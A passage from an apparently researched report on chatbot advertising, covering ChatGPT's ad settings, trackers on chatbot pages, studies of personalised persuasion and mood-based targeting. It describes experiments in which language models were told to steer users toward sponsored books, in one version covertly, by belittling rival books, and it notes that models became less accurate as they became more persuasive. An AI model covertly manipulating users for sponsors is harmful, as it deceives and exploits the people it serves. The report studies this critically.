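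OpenAI also uses a pixel and a "Conversions API" to measure and improve campaigns, according to EconoTimes. Such tools let an advertiser's website send back data on what people do after they click an ad. An advertiser can ask OpenAI to optimise for conversions as well as clicks, in which case the system tries to find the people most likely to buy, sign up or, for the loan ad, borrow.

### What users can switch off

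Users of the free and Go plans can change how ChatGPT chooses their ads, and they can avoid ads altogether in several ways. These options differ in what they leave in place.

| Option | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off "Personalize ads" | Use of other chats, ad history and ad topics | Ads chosen from the current chat, with general location and language |
| Turn off only "Past chats and memory" | Use of past chats and memory | Personalisation from earlier interactions with ads |
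| Delete ads data | Use of the stored ad history and topics | Chats and memories; the deleted data can stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days |
| Use Temporary Chat | Ads in that chat, and any use or updating of memory | Ads in ordinary chats |
| Choose the free plan without ads | All ads in ChatGPT | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools, such as image generation |
| Pay for Plus or Pro | All ads in ChatGPT | A higher subscription price |

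Deleting ads data leaves the user's chats and memories in place, so if personalisation is still on, the system could presumably infer many of the same topics again. Someone who wants to stop their history from being used has to turn off personalisation as well.

Reacting to an ad can also affect which ads a person sees later. When personalisation is on, OpenAI can use the fact that someone hid an ad, so a person who hides an ad for diet pills may still be giving the company information. OpenAI says that clicking or hiding an ad does not add anything to ChatGPT's memory. However, if the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an ad, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats, as it can with any other.

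The default settings matter because many people never change them. OpenAI's help page does not state whether personalisation starts on or off. Its picture of the settings screen shows both "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory" switched on, and its instructions explain how to turn personalisation off, which suggests that users have to opt out.

It is also unclear whether turning off personalisation stops advertisers from targeting people through a list of their details, known as a custom audience. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there, which implies that custom audiences depend on personalisation. But the text beside the personalisation switch, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, mentions only "past chats, activity, and preferences".

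For a single sensitive question, Temporary Chat is probably the best of these options. It is free, shows no ads and keeps the exchange out of memory. But the user has to remember to turn it on before typing, and people often begin with a harmless question and only later get to what is worrying them.

### Trackers on chatbot pages

A conversation can also affect the ads someone sees outside the chatbot. Many websites contain trackers, small pieces of code from other companies that report on visitors. If a chatbot's web page contains them, an advertising company may learn that someone used the chatbot and perhaps what they asked. The ad settings described above do not control this tracking.

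OpenAI shares some data about its users to advertise ChatGPT elsewhere. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that the company turned on marketing cookies for free users by default in spring 2026. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a browser. OpenAI says it gives social networks and advertising platforms identifiers such as cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed emails, along with basic facts such as whether someone signed up for the free plan, but not the content of chats. Users can turn off this sharing under a separate setting called "Marketing Privacy".

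*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on other chatbots. The researchers created a new account on each of 20 popular chatbots and typed the same request, "pregnancy test near me". It combines a health matter with a question about location, which a person might not want an advertiser to know. The researchers recorded everything the browser sent while the page loaded and the chatbot replied. They then searched the recordings for the request, the address of the chat page, and the test user's name and email, including encoded and hashed versions.

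They found that 17 of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. All 17 included analytics services, which measure how people use a site, and 12 included advertising services. SeaArt, one of the chatbots that shared most widely, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session, including Google, Meta, TikTok and Pinterest.

The other three were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because their owners, Google and Meta, run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and don't need to send data to outside companies. Duck.ai has a better claim to privacy because it removes users' IP addresses before passing their requests to the companies that run the models.

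The most serious leaks involved the text of the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the request and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what appears on a visitor's screen so that a site's owner can study how people use it. The recordings also contained the test user's name and email, because these appeared on the page. Genspark separately sent the full request to Google to display a map. Kimi put the request in the web page's title, which an advertising tag then passed to Google.

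A more common leak was the chat's address or identifier, which the researchers report for 15 of the 20. Their detailed results seem to include Gemini in that count, although it contacted only Google's own domains, so the number sharing with outsiders may be slightly lower. ChatGPT is also among the 15, but the researchers did not find it sending the request text to any outside company. An identifier lets the recipient connect several pieces of information to the same chat, though it does not reveal what someone asked. If anyone with the link can open the page, it also leads to the conversation itself.

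Some chatbots also sent information that could connect a visit to a particular person. SeaArt sent a hashed email address to TikTok, and Perplexity sent one to Singular, a marketing analytics company. Hashing hides the address but always turns the same address into the same code. If a shoe shop also sends TikTok a customer's hashed email address, TikTok can match the shopper to the SeaArt user.

The study was limited to one request, in one session per chatbot, on the web and not in mobile apps. The researchers used Chrome, which lacked the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox, so Safari and Firefox users may be less exposed. They measured only what the chatbots sent. A company that receives a question about pregnancy tests could use it to choose an ad, but the study did not test whether any did.

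Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and when the researchers repeated the request in that mode, they found no content or identity information going to any outside company. But Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, the three that sent whole passages of conversation to Microsoft, had no private mode. Their privacy policies listed some of the companies that received users' data but not Microsoft Clarity.

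## Whether personal information makes persuasion stronger

The last step from disclosure to harm, the ad's effect on the person who sees it, is the hardest to document. Critics of chatbot advertising tend to assume that a system that knows someone well can find the appeal that person is least able to resist. Researchers have tested versions of this idea by giving a persuader some facts about people and checking whether this makes it more persuasive, and their estimates range from a large advantage to almost none.

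### Matching ads to personality

The best-known test, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), used three Facebook ad campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target users by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database linking likes to personality test results, so they could reach introverts by targeting people who liked "Stargate" and extraverts by targeting people who liked "Making People Laugh".

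Their largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, then showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw an ad written for their own personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other kind, but no more likely to click. In a campaign for a crossword app, the researchers matched ads to openness to experience, which reflects how much someone prefers novelty to the familiar. Matched ads led to about 1.3 times as many installs, but only people low in openness responded reliably. For a puzzle game with an introverted audience, an ad that began "Phew! Hard day?" led people to install the game about 1.2 times as often as the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action".

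These ratios describe rare events. In the beauty campaign, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing a matched ad, compared with about 10 in 100,000 after a mismatched one. A retailer would welcome about 50% more sales, but almost every woman who saw a matched ad bought nothing.

*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objected that the design could not show that matching caused the extra purchases. Facebook's software predicts who in an advertiser's chosen audience will respond to each ad and favours those people, so the ad does not reach a random selection of that audience. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach women with different incomes or shopping habits, and those differences might explain the extra purchases.

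In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted the general risk of bias but argued that it was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives their argument some support, because each kind of ad did better with the audience it was written for, and a bias in favour of one ad or one audience would not produce that pattern. But the pattern doesn't rule out bias, because Facebook's software could have picked a different mix of women for every combination of ad and audience.

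Later research has strengthened the general objection. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) showed that a major ad platform's testing tool gave each ad a different mix of users, even during the test. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues warn that studies using those companies' tools lack true random assignment. The Facebook campaigns are good evidence that matched ads sold more, but weaker evidence that the matched wording was the reason.

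Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers control who sees which ad, but participants rate ads instead of buying things. Matz tested AI-written ads this way in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In one study, participants said how much they would pay for an iPhone after reading ads written for different personalities. For the ad aimed at extraverts, an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion went with an extra $33. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more extraverted than five people in six. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could plausibly be chance. Participants didn't have to pay the prices they named, so both figures probably overstate what people would really pay.

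Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people a one-line phone ad written by either a person or GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The ad targeted either openness or neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed by emotions. After seeing GPT-3.5's openness ad, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for others who saw it. The neuroticism ad was not more persuasive to the people it targeted. People high in neuroticism rated their intention to buy at 3.77, compared with 4.15 for others, a difference that could be due to chance.

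The openness result is weaker than it looks because it compares different people's reactions to one ad. People high in openness may be keener on new phones regardless of the ad. The neuroticism result is evidence that targeting a person's weak point does not always persuade them. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become more cautious when an ad plays on their anxieties.

The same researchers then asked 800 people to choose between complete ads, with pictures, made by AI and by humans. These ads used general techniques, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and no information about the viewer. People preferred the AI version 59% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5's personality-based ads had only done as well as the human ones. The experiment didn't test whether general appeals work better than personal ones. It compared AI ads with human ads and used much newer models, and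 one of the researchers picked the most appealing AI version.

### Personal details in a conversation

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a one-line ad cannot do. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to argue more convincingly.

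Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a human without such details. When the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Later papers cite this result as evidence for the power of personalisation, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because GPT-4 differed from the human opponents both in being an AI and in having the details.

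A fair test of personalisation compares GPT-4 with personal details against GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying they had made a calculation error and the correct value was 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their best estimate is that personal details raised the odds by 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. On the same scale as the 64% figure, GPT-4 with details would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, with a range of 49% to 69%.

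The experiment's results are therefore consistent with personal details helping a lot or not at all. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, which is too few to tell. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) appeared the month after the correction but still presents the 81% figure as confirming that personalisation is "a decisive factor".

A much larger experiment points to a small effect from personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

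The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. In one of these, the researchers trained the model on personalised conversations, and in the other, a second model used the personal data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

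Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points without personalisation, and that personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, or about 5% more persuasion. No method of personalising added more than one point. Because the experiment was so large, the plausible range for the average is narrow, from 0.22 to 0.64 points. Several other changes that they measured in the same way had much larger effects, although training models to copy persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

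| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
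| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so two extra claims were associated with a larger increase than the use of personal information was. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

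### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments using different comparisons. In the beauty and crossword campaigns, Matz and colleagues compared a matched ad with one written for the opposite personality. An ad full of dancing strangers may put off a quiet person, so part of the gap may come from the mismatched ad doing worse than an ordinary one would. For the puzzle game, they compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one, and the advantage was smaller. The headline result of the GPT-4 debates compares GPT-4 with a human opponent. Only Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure precisely the difference between the same kind of chatbot with and without personal information.

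The type of message also matters. A one-line ad can't be adjusted as someone reads it, so knowing the reader in advance could help a good deal. In a conversation, people reveal their views as they go, so even a chatbot that starts with no information can adapt. This probably narrowed the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. OpenAI's contextual ads in ChatGPT already draw on the current chat, so memory can add only what the person has not already said there. It may add a lot when someone is asking about dinner but very little when they are asking about mattresses.

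The persuaders in these experiments also had much less information about people than a chatbot's memory may hold. A personality score or party affiliation describes a person only crudely, while a memory might record that someone has rheumatoid arthritis or has missed mortgage payments. The closest match to such a memory is the written explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models, because it was personal, in the participant's own words and directly relevant to the topic. Even so, it increased persuasion by less than a point. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that knowing a person allows unusually precise persuasion, at least for political opinions.

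But these experiments mainly varied the wording of a message while keeping the product or political position fixed, whereas OpenAI uses memory mainly to choose which ad to show. A person behind on the mortgage might click on a loan ad because they need money that week, even if its wording is dull. So weak effects from tailored wording don't show that memory-based selection has a weak effect. Any outside estimate would be risky, because the size of that effect depends on purchases and clicks that only the platform can observe.

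### Steering a purchase without a long history

A chatbot may be able to persuade people without their history if it can write the recommendation itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each participant picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. For each session, the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

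Some participants used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The researchers told the other three versions to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these three came with labels and an advance warning, and another was also told to hide the steering. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured.

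| Version | People who chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

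The difference in how often people chose sponsored books with the search engine and with the neutral chatbot was small enough to be chance. People chose them much more often when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and all five models could do so. The models mostly persuaded people by making the unsponsored books seem less appealing, either adding caveats or describing them in a dull line or two. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end with a sponsored choice.

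The chatbots also tailored their pitches to the individual reader much more often when a book was sponsored, even without a long-term history. Readers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this, though the link was weaker than for caveats about rival books. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so some readers may have been easier to persuade and also led the chatbots to use the tactics more.

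Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot really convinced people. They offered every participant $1 in place of the book, and those who had faced a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. But only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, even though the cheapest one in the catalogue cost $2.99. Most participants apparently didn't care much about the book they had picked, and people are easy to steer when they don't care about the choice. The experiment can't show that a chatbot could push someone into a loan or an expensive phone contract as easily.

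The study also tested a different product from ChatGPT's current ads, which are labeled and appear below the answer. The neutral chatbot is the closest match and barely affected people's choices, but even that chatbot mixed sponsored books into its own recommendations. The 61% figure measures what could happen if OpenAI stopped separating ads from answers.

That makes some small details of the system important. OpenAI has a model write a neutral introduction to each ad, and a few warmer words there would move it towards the persuasive version. Users can also message some advertisers through an ad. If an advertiser answered with its own sales chatbot, the conversation would be fairly similar to those in the book experiment.

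### Whether people notice ads inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising* (since retitled *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put personalised ads inside its answers. As a user chatted, the system inferred their age group, interests and personality, and kept a profile that it used to help choose which products to mention. Someone asking for help with a plan might find a particular brand among the suggestions.

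The researchers told 179 Americans that the study was assessing the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for about half an hour with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads marked by a small "Sponsored" link. Most people in the groups with ads noticed brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant wrote, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it.

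People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, particularly when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested. Labelling the ads reversed this effect and made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once the researchers explained what the system did, participants commonly called it manipulative. Several had tried to stop the ads by asking the chatbot, which suggests that people don't look for a settings menu first.

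The study is often relevant to arguments about personalised chatbot ads, but it can't isolate the effect of personalisation because both groups that saw ads got personalised ones. The ads were also unusually frequent, with about eight product mentions per conversation, and the researchers measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases. The study's clearest lesson is that people extend their trust in an answer to an ad placed within it.

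ChatGPT's layout avoids most of this problem. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. When the ads were labelled, preferences shifted towards placing them at the end. People generally disliked the positions where ads were easiest to notice, so a company that wants more clicks has a reason to move its ads to places users like less. The researchers asked participants which ad they would click if they had to choose one, and did not record real clicks.

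Telling people about the targeting may not protect them either. In the book experiment, labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by about six percentage points, which could have been due to chance. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that political ads matched to people's openness remained more persuasive than mismatched ads even after a warning. If this carries over to ChatGPT, the menu that explains why someone got an ad will make the system more transparent without making the ad much less effective.

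### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combined real long-term chat histories, real ads and real purchases, with memory switched on or off at random. There is little research on personalisation of any kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed the experiments on AI persuasion and found only one that explicitly used personalisation.

*MERIT* (2026) addresses memory more directly than most studies. It describes an AI system for selling insurance. After each conversation with a customer, the system stores a summary, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, a record of which arguments worked at each turn, and any concessions made in the negotiation. It retrieves these before replying to that customer the next time. The customers are personas, or character profiles, so the study can't show what real people would do with their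 own money.

The design is still a useful warning because it records what persuaded a customer, while ChatGPT stores facts about the person. For example, it might record that a customer gave in when the agent mentioned their two children, rather than just that they have two children. OpenAI already uses earlier clicks on ads for personalisation, which is a much cruder record of what works on someone.

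OpenAI is well placed to run the missing experiment. It could take adults who had agreed to personalised ads and randomly assign half to ads chosen only from the current chat. The auction, the advertisers and the ad labels would stay the same. Ad platforms already run similar tests, withholding a campaign from a random group to find out how many sales it caused.

The researchers would have to compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never saw a particular ad. Memory changes who sees each ad, so comparing only the people who saw a loan ad would bring back the problem that Eckles and colleagues identified on Facebook. If memory raised purchases as much as matching did in the beauty campaign, from 10 to 15 in every 100,000 people, each group would also need between 700,000 and 800,000 people for a good chance of detecting the increase. Few academic teams could run a test that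 large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

Besides counting sales, the researchers would need to ask buyers some weeks later whether they regretted the purchase, and check how many had returned the product, cancelled the subscription or fallen behind on the loan. Sales alone would not be enough, because ads based on memory could increase sales by showing people things they actually want.

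## Reaching people when they are vulnerable

An ad's timing can matter even if its wording is ordinary. A casino ad that is easy to ignore on most days may be much harder to resist on the day someone loses their job. Personal information can help a company identify such days.

### Calo's argument

In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the American law professor Calo (2014) argued that companies would learn to approach each customer when they were least able to act in their own interest. He began with a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products in these "prime vulnerability moments". He then imagined a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when they are least likely to resist.

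A company could find such moments by searching millions of transactions for cases where customers departed from their usual behaviour in a way that made the company money. It would record the circumstances, such as the time of day or a recent event, and wait for them to recur. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, a jeweller could profit from the pattern without knowing why it exists. The ad system in the loan example learned about money worries in much the same way.

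Skilled salespeople have always sensed weakness in a customer, but each can deal with only a few people at a time. Mass advertising reaches millions but mostly relies on what is true of people in general, such as that $9.99 looks cheaper than $10. Calo thinks the new danger is combining the two, which he calls the "systemization of the personal". He also notes that phones let companies choose when to approach someone. In 1972, American regulators gave people who bought from door-to-door sellers a cooling-off period, partly because the seller had chosen the time and place.

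Unlike the doughnut shop's text, ChatGPT's ads appear in conversations that the user has started. But people often start a conversation because something has gone wrong, so the company doesn't have to search for a moment when they are vulnerable. An ad can therefore reach someone at a bad time without any use of memory, even if they have turned off personalisation.

Calo treats vulnerability as a temporary condition that can affect anyone, whereas many laws protect fixed groups such as children or the elderly. He relied partly on research suggesting that each decision depletes willpower, but large replication studies have since found little or no such effect. His broader point does not depend on this research, since panic, grief and lack of sleep can affect judgement. He admitted that his article was partly speculative, but noted that lists of people considered easy to exploit, known as "sucker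 lists", were already on sale.

### When better data helps or harms

Knowing more about customers can also help a company offer them better products. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when each outcome should occur. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user learns which by using it.

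Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are until the gloss wears off and their faults show. Other bad products disappoint sooner or later, and good products never do. The user knows that glossy products exist but can't identify them. The platform can, because it has data on how similar people reacted.

To see what this knowledge is worth, suppose a sleep app is worth $30 a month if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The user thinks it has an even chance of working, so they will pay up to $15, and the platform charges that much. Half of the apps that don't work are glossy.

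- **The platform knows no more than the user.** The user pays $15 for something worth $15 on average, and so breaks even over many such purchases.
- **The platform knows that the app is glossy.** It therefore knows that the app doesn't work, but can still charge $15. As the months pass without an obvious failure, the user grows more confident, and the price can rise towards $20. The user loses every payment.
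- **The platform knows that the app is not glossy.** That rules out half of the bad apps, so the chance that this one works is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two in three. The user pays $15 at first for something worth $20 on average.

The platform's choice of which app to recommend depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a user with a bad app will soon discover the fault and stop paying, so the platform earns more by recommending an app that probably works. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in this case better data benefits both the platform and the user. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more from the bad app, and the user is worse off than if the platform had no extra data.

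Having more products to choose from can make this worse. When gloss lasts a long time and the user has similar expectations of many products, each additional product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one. An ad system that chooses among thousands of advertisers has many such chances.

The harmful result depends on users not realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully informed users could treat an unexpected recommendation as a warning sign, which would stop the platform from exploiting its knowledge. This is a reason to tell people how platforms target ads at them, although warnings had disappointing effects in the experiments on personalised persuasion.

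The model is theoretical and was not tested on a real platform. It also assumes that the platform collects the price of the product, whereas OpenAI often earns money when someone clicks on an ad. A platform paid per click already has its money by the time a customer discovers a fault, so it probably has less reason to favour good products.

The model also leaves out moods, since gloss is a property of a product rather than of a person who is vulnerable at a particular time. But desperation may have a similar effect to gloss by making a product seem better than it is. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the model's creators, makes a related point in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, saying that platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying and may use them for gain.

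Users in the model benefit when a product's gloss is short-lived, and they can stop buying as soon as they learn the truth. If the model extends to moods, a short period of distress would be fairly harmless only if people could easily reverse what they did during it. Someone who cancels a sleep app after one bad week loses $15, but someone who signs a two-year loan in the same week is still repaying it long after the panic has gone.

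### Facebook and teenagers' moods

Facebook has been accused of helping advertisers find such moments among teenagers. In May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page document from the company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts and interactions when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "anxious" or a "failure". It reportedly explained how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

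Hamilton notes in *Facebook Denies Targeting Emotionally Vulnerable Users* that the newspaper did not publish the document, so other outlets had to rely on its account. The quoted passages include weekly mood patterns. WARC, a marketing publication, reported one that described Monday to Thursday as a time for "building confidence" and the weekend as a time for "broadcasting achievements".

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the article misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. But Facebook confirmed that an advertiser had received the research and that the work had bypassed the company's normal review process.

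Facebook's denial doesn't rule out a less direct kind of targeting. An advertiser that learns teenagers tend to feel insecure early in the week can buy more ads on Mondays without a tool that detects any one teenager's mood.

A former Facebook executive later made much stronger claims to a US Senate subcommittee, in testimony transcribed in *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook’s Courtship of China* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Wynn-Williams, who worked on public policy at the company from 2011 to 2017, said under oath that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, the company treated it as a good time to sell her a beauty product.

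At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document she had provided showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* describes an internal chat in which a policy director asked whether Facebook was researching young mothers' emotional state, and a colleague answered "yes". Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement.

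| Claim | Support | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook analysed how young people express emotions, and an advertiser received the results | Press accounts of the leaked document | Confirmed in 2017 |
| Facebook could detect when teenagers felt worthless or anxious | Press accounts of the document; Wynn-Williams's testimony | Said the data was anonymous and aggregated |
| Facebook was developing tools to target insecure teenagers | Blumenthal's description of an internal document | Denied offering such tools |
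| Facebook told advertisers when teenagers felt low, including after a deleted selfie | Wynn-Williams's testimony | Denied |

There is good evidence that Facebook studied young people's emotions and that the research reached an advertiser, but weaker evidence that ads were targeted according to teenagers' moods. Wynn-Williams was a senior insider testifying under oath, but she worked on policy, not on the ad system. Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, has since questioned whether the company had a motive for this. According to EMARKETER, he said during a trial over harm to young users that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group and that they don't click on ads. That makes a large programme of mood-based targeting less likely but doesn't rule out smaller ones.

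Meta could do more to settle the matter. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company's chief executive that Meta had not fully answered his questions about the allegations more than a year after he first asked (Grassley, 2026).

### Grief, insomnia and debt

Facebook had to infer sadness from posts and deleted photographs, whereas people often tell a chatbot directly that they are sad. *Advertising to the distressed*, the essay in BMJ, focuses on these disclosures and estimates that about 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users use the chatbot for emotional support. Many people cannot get adequate mental healthcare, so they turn to a service that is free and always available. The essay argues that they give up their most sensitive information in exchange.

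In the essay's examples, someone who discusses insomnia may later get ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone worried about their body may get ads for weight-loss programmes or cosmetic procedures. The company might classify these people as "easily deflated" or "receptive to emotional messaging", and the ads might worsen the problem that led them to seek help.

The essay is more convincing about the risk than about current practice. It doesn't identify a chatbot company that uses those labels. Its main evidence is extracts from four privacy policies. ChatGPT's extract is about sharing data with suppliers such as hosting and payment companies, which has little to do with choosing ads, but Character.AI's does mention "tailored advertising".

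The essay, Calo's article and the economic model don't measure any harm from such ads. Measuring it would be difficult because susceptible people attract more of the relevant ads. If people who see many betting ads lose more money, the ads may have increased their gambling, or they may have been shown the ads because they already gambled. A good study would have to randomly assign who sees the ads.

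Even without such measurements, the three kinds of trouble carry different risks. Calo imagines someone who records a parent's death on a social network and later gets ads with a heart-wrenching father-and-son theme. A chatbot may learn of the death sooner, for instance if the person asks for help with a eulogy. That person may have to choose a funeral within days, and few people arrange enough funerals to learn what a fair price is. In the economic model's terms, a poor or overpriced service could keep its gloss indefinitely.

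Insomnia also makes it hard to learn from experience whether a treatment works. Sleep varies from night to night and often improves by itself, so a useless supplement can seem to work for months. The time of day may matter too. OpenAI can use it to choose ads in Europe, and a person typing at three in the morning is tired and probably wants immediate relief.

Conversations about debt can reveal financial trouble before it arrives. The mortgage memory that Garimella found included due dates, so an ad system with access to it could predict when the person would be most desperate for money. A loan taken out then would solve the immediate problem, but its full cost might become clear only months later.

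### When a timely ad helps

The same information can lead to a useful ad. Someone who has just admitted to being in debt may benefit more than most people from a good budgeting tool, and might never have looked for one. Blocking all financial ads for people with money problems would protect them from bad loans, but would also hide free debt advice and cheaper refinancing. Calo accepts that personal data often helps customers, as when a hotel remembers that a guest needs a hypoallergenic pillow.

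Calo proposes that the law intervene only where the interests of the company and the customer clearly diverge. His example is a florist that raises its price because it knows a customer has just fought with their spouse. For loans, this suggests asking whether the lender profits from the borrower's mistakes. A lender that earns most of its money from late fees profits from them, while one that loses money when borrowers default has a reason to avoid people who can't repay. The test is harder to apply to an ad platform, which may earn the same from a click on either lender's ad. Calo concedes that people disagree about whether more relevant ads serve customers' interests.

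Another test is whether the person would approve of the influence if they understood it and had time to think. Many people in debt would probably be glad to have seen the ad for the budgeting tool, even after learning that a conversation about their debts had prompted it. Fewer would approve of an expensive loan offer timed for the day before a mortgage payment, even if they had clicked on it right away.

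A good outcome doesn't prove that a person would have agreed to the method used to influence them. In Susser and colleagues' example of the friends who secretly post articles about alcohol, the person drinks less but still feels manipulated. Similarly, someone might benefit from a sleep course and still resent an ad for it that drew on what they had told a chatbot about their mother's death.

It also matters whether an ad responds to a need or depends on poor judgement. A person who is short of rent needs money, and it isn't wrong to offer it on fair terms. The offer exploits them if it succeeds mainly because they are too frightened to compare it with others. One way to check is to ask whether they would make the same choice a few days later, when they still need the money but can think more clearly. A company could look for signs of exploitation in its own records by comparing how often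 people cancel or return purchases made after distressed conversations with how often they do so for purchases made after ordinary ones.

An auction based on bids and predicted clicks doesn't account for these distinctions. A charity that offers free debt advice earns nothing from a new client, so it can't bid much for a click. A lender that makes a large profit from customers who misjudge its terms can bid far more. Unless the platform gives enough weight to the customer's interests, or excludes such lenders, a person in debt is more likely to see an ad for the loan than for the advice.

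## Keeping sensitive topics out of ad targeting

An ad auction gives no special protection to someone who is grieving or in debt, so chatbot companies add rules about sensitive topics. A promise about where ads appear is easy to mistake for a promise about how the company chooses them.

### Three kinds of promise

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that they can't pay the rent, and on Thursday asks it for a soup recipe.

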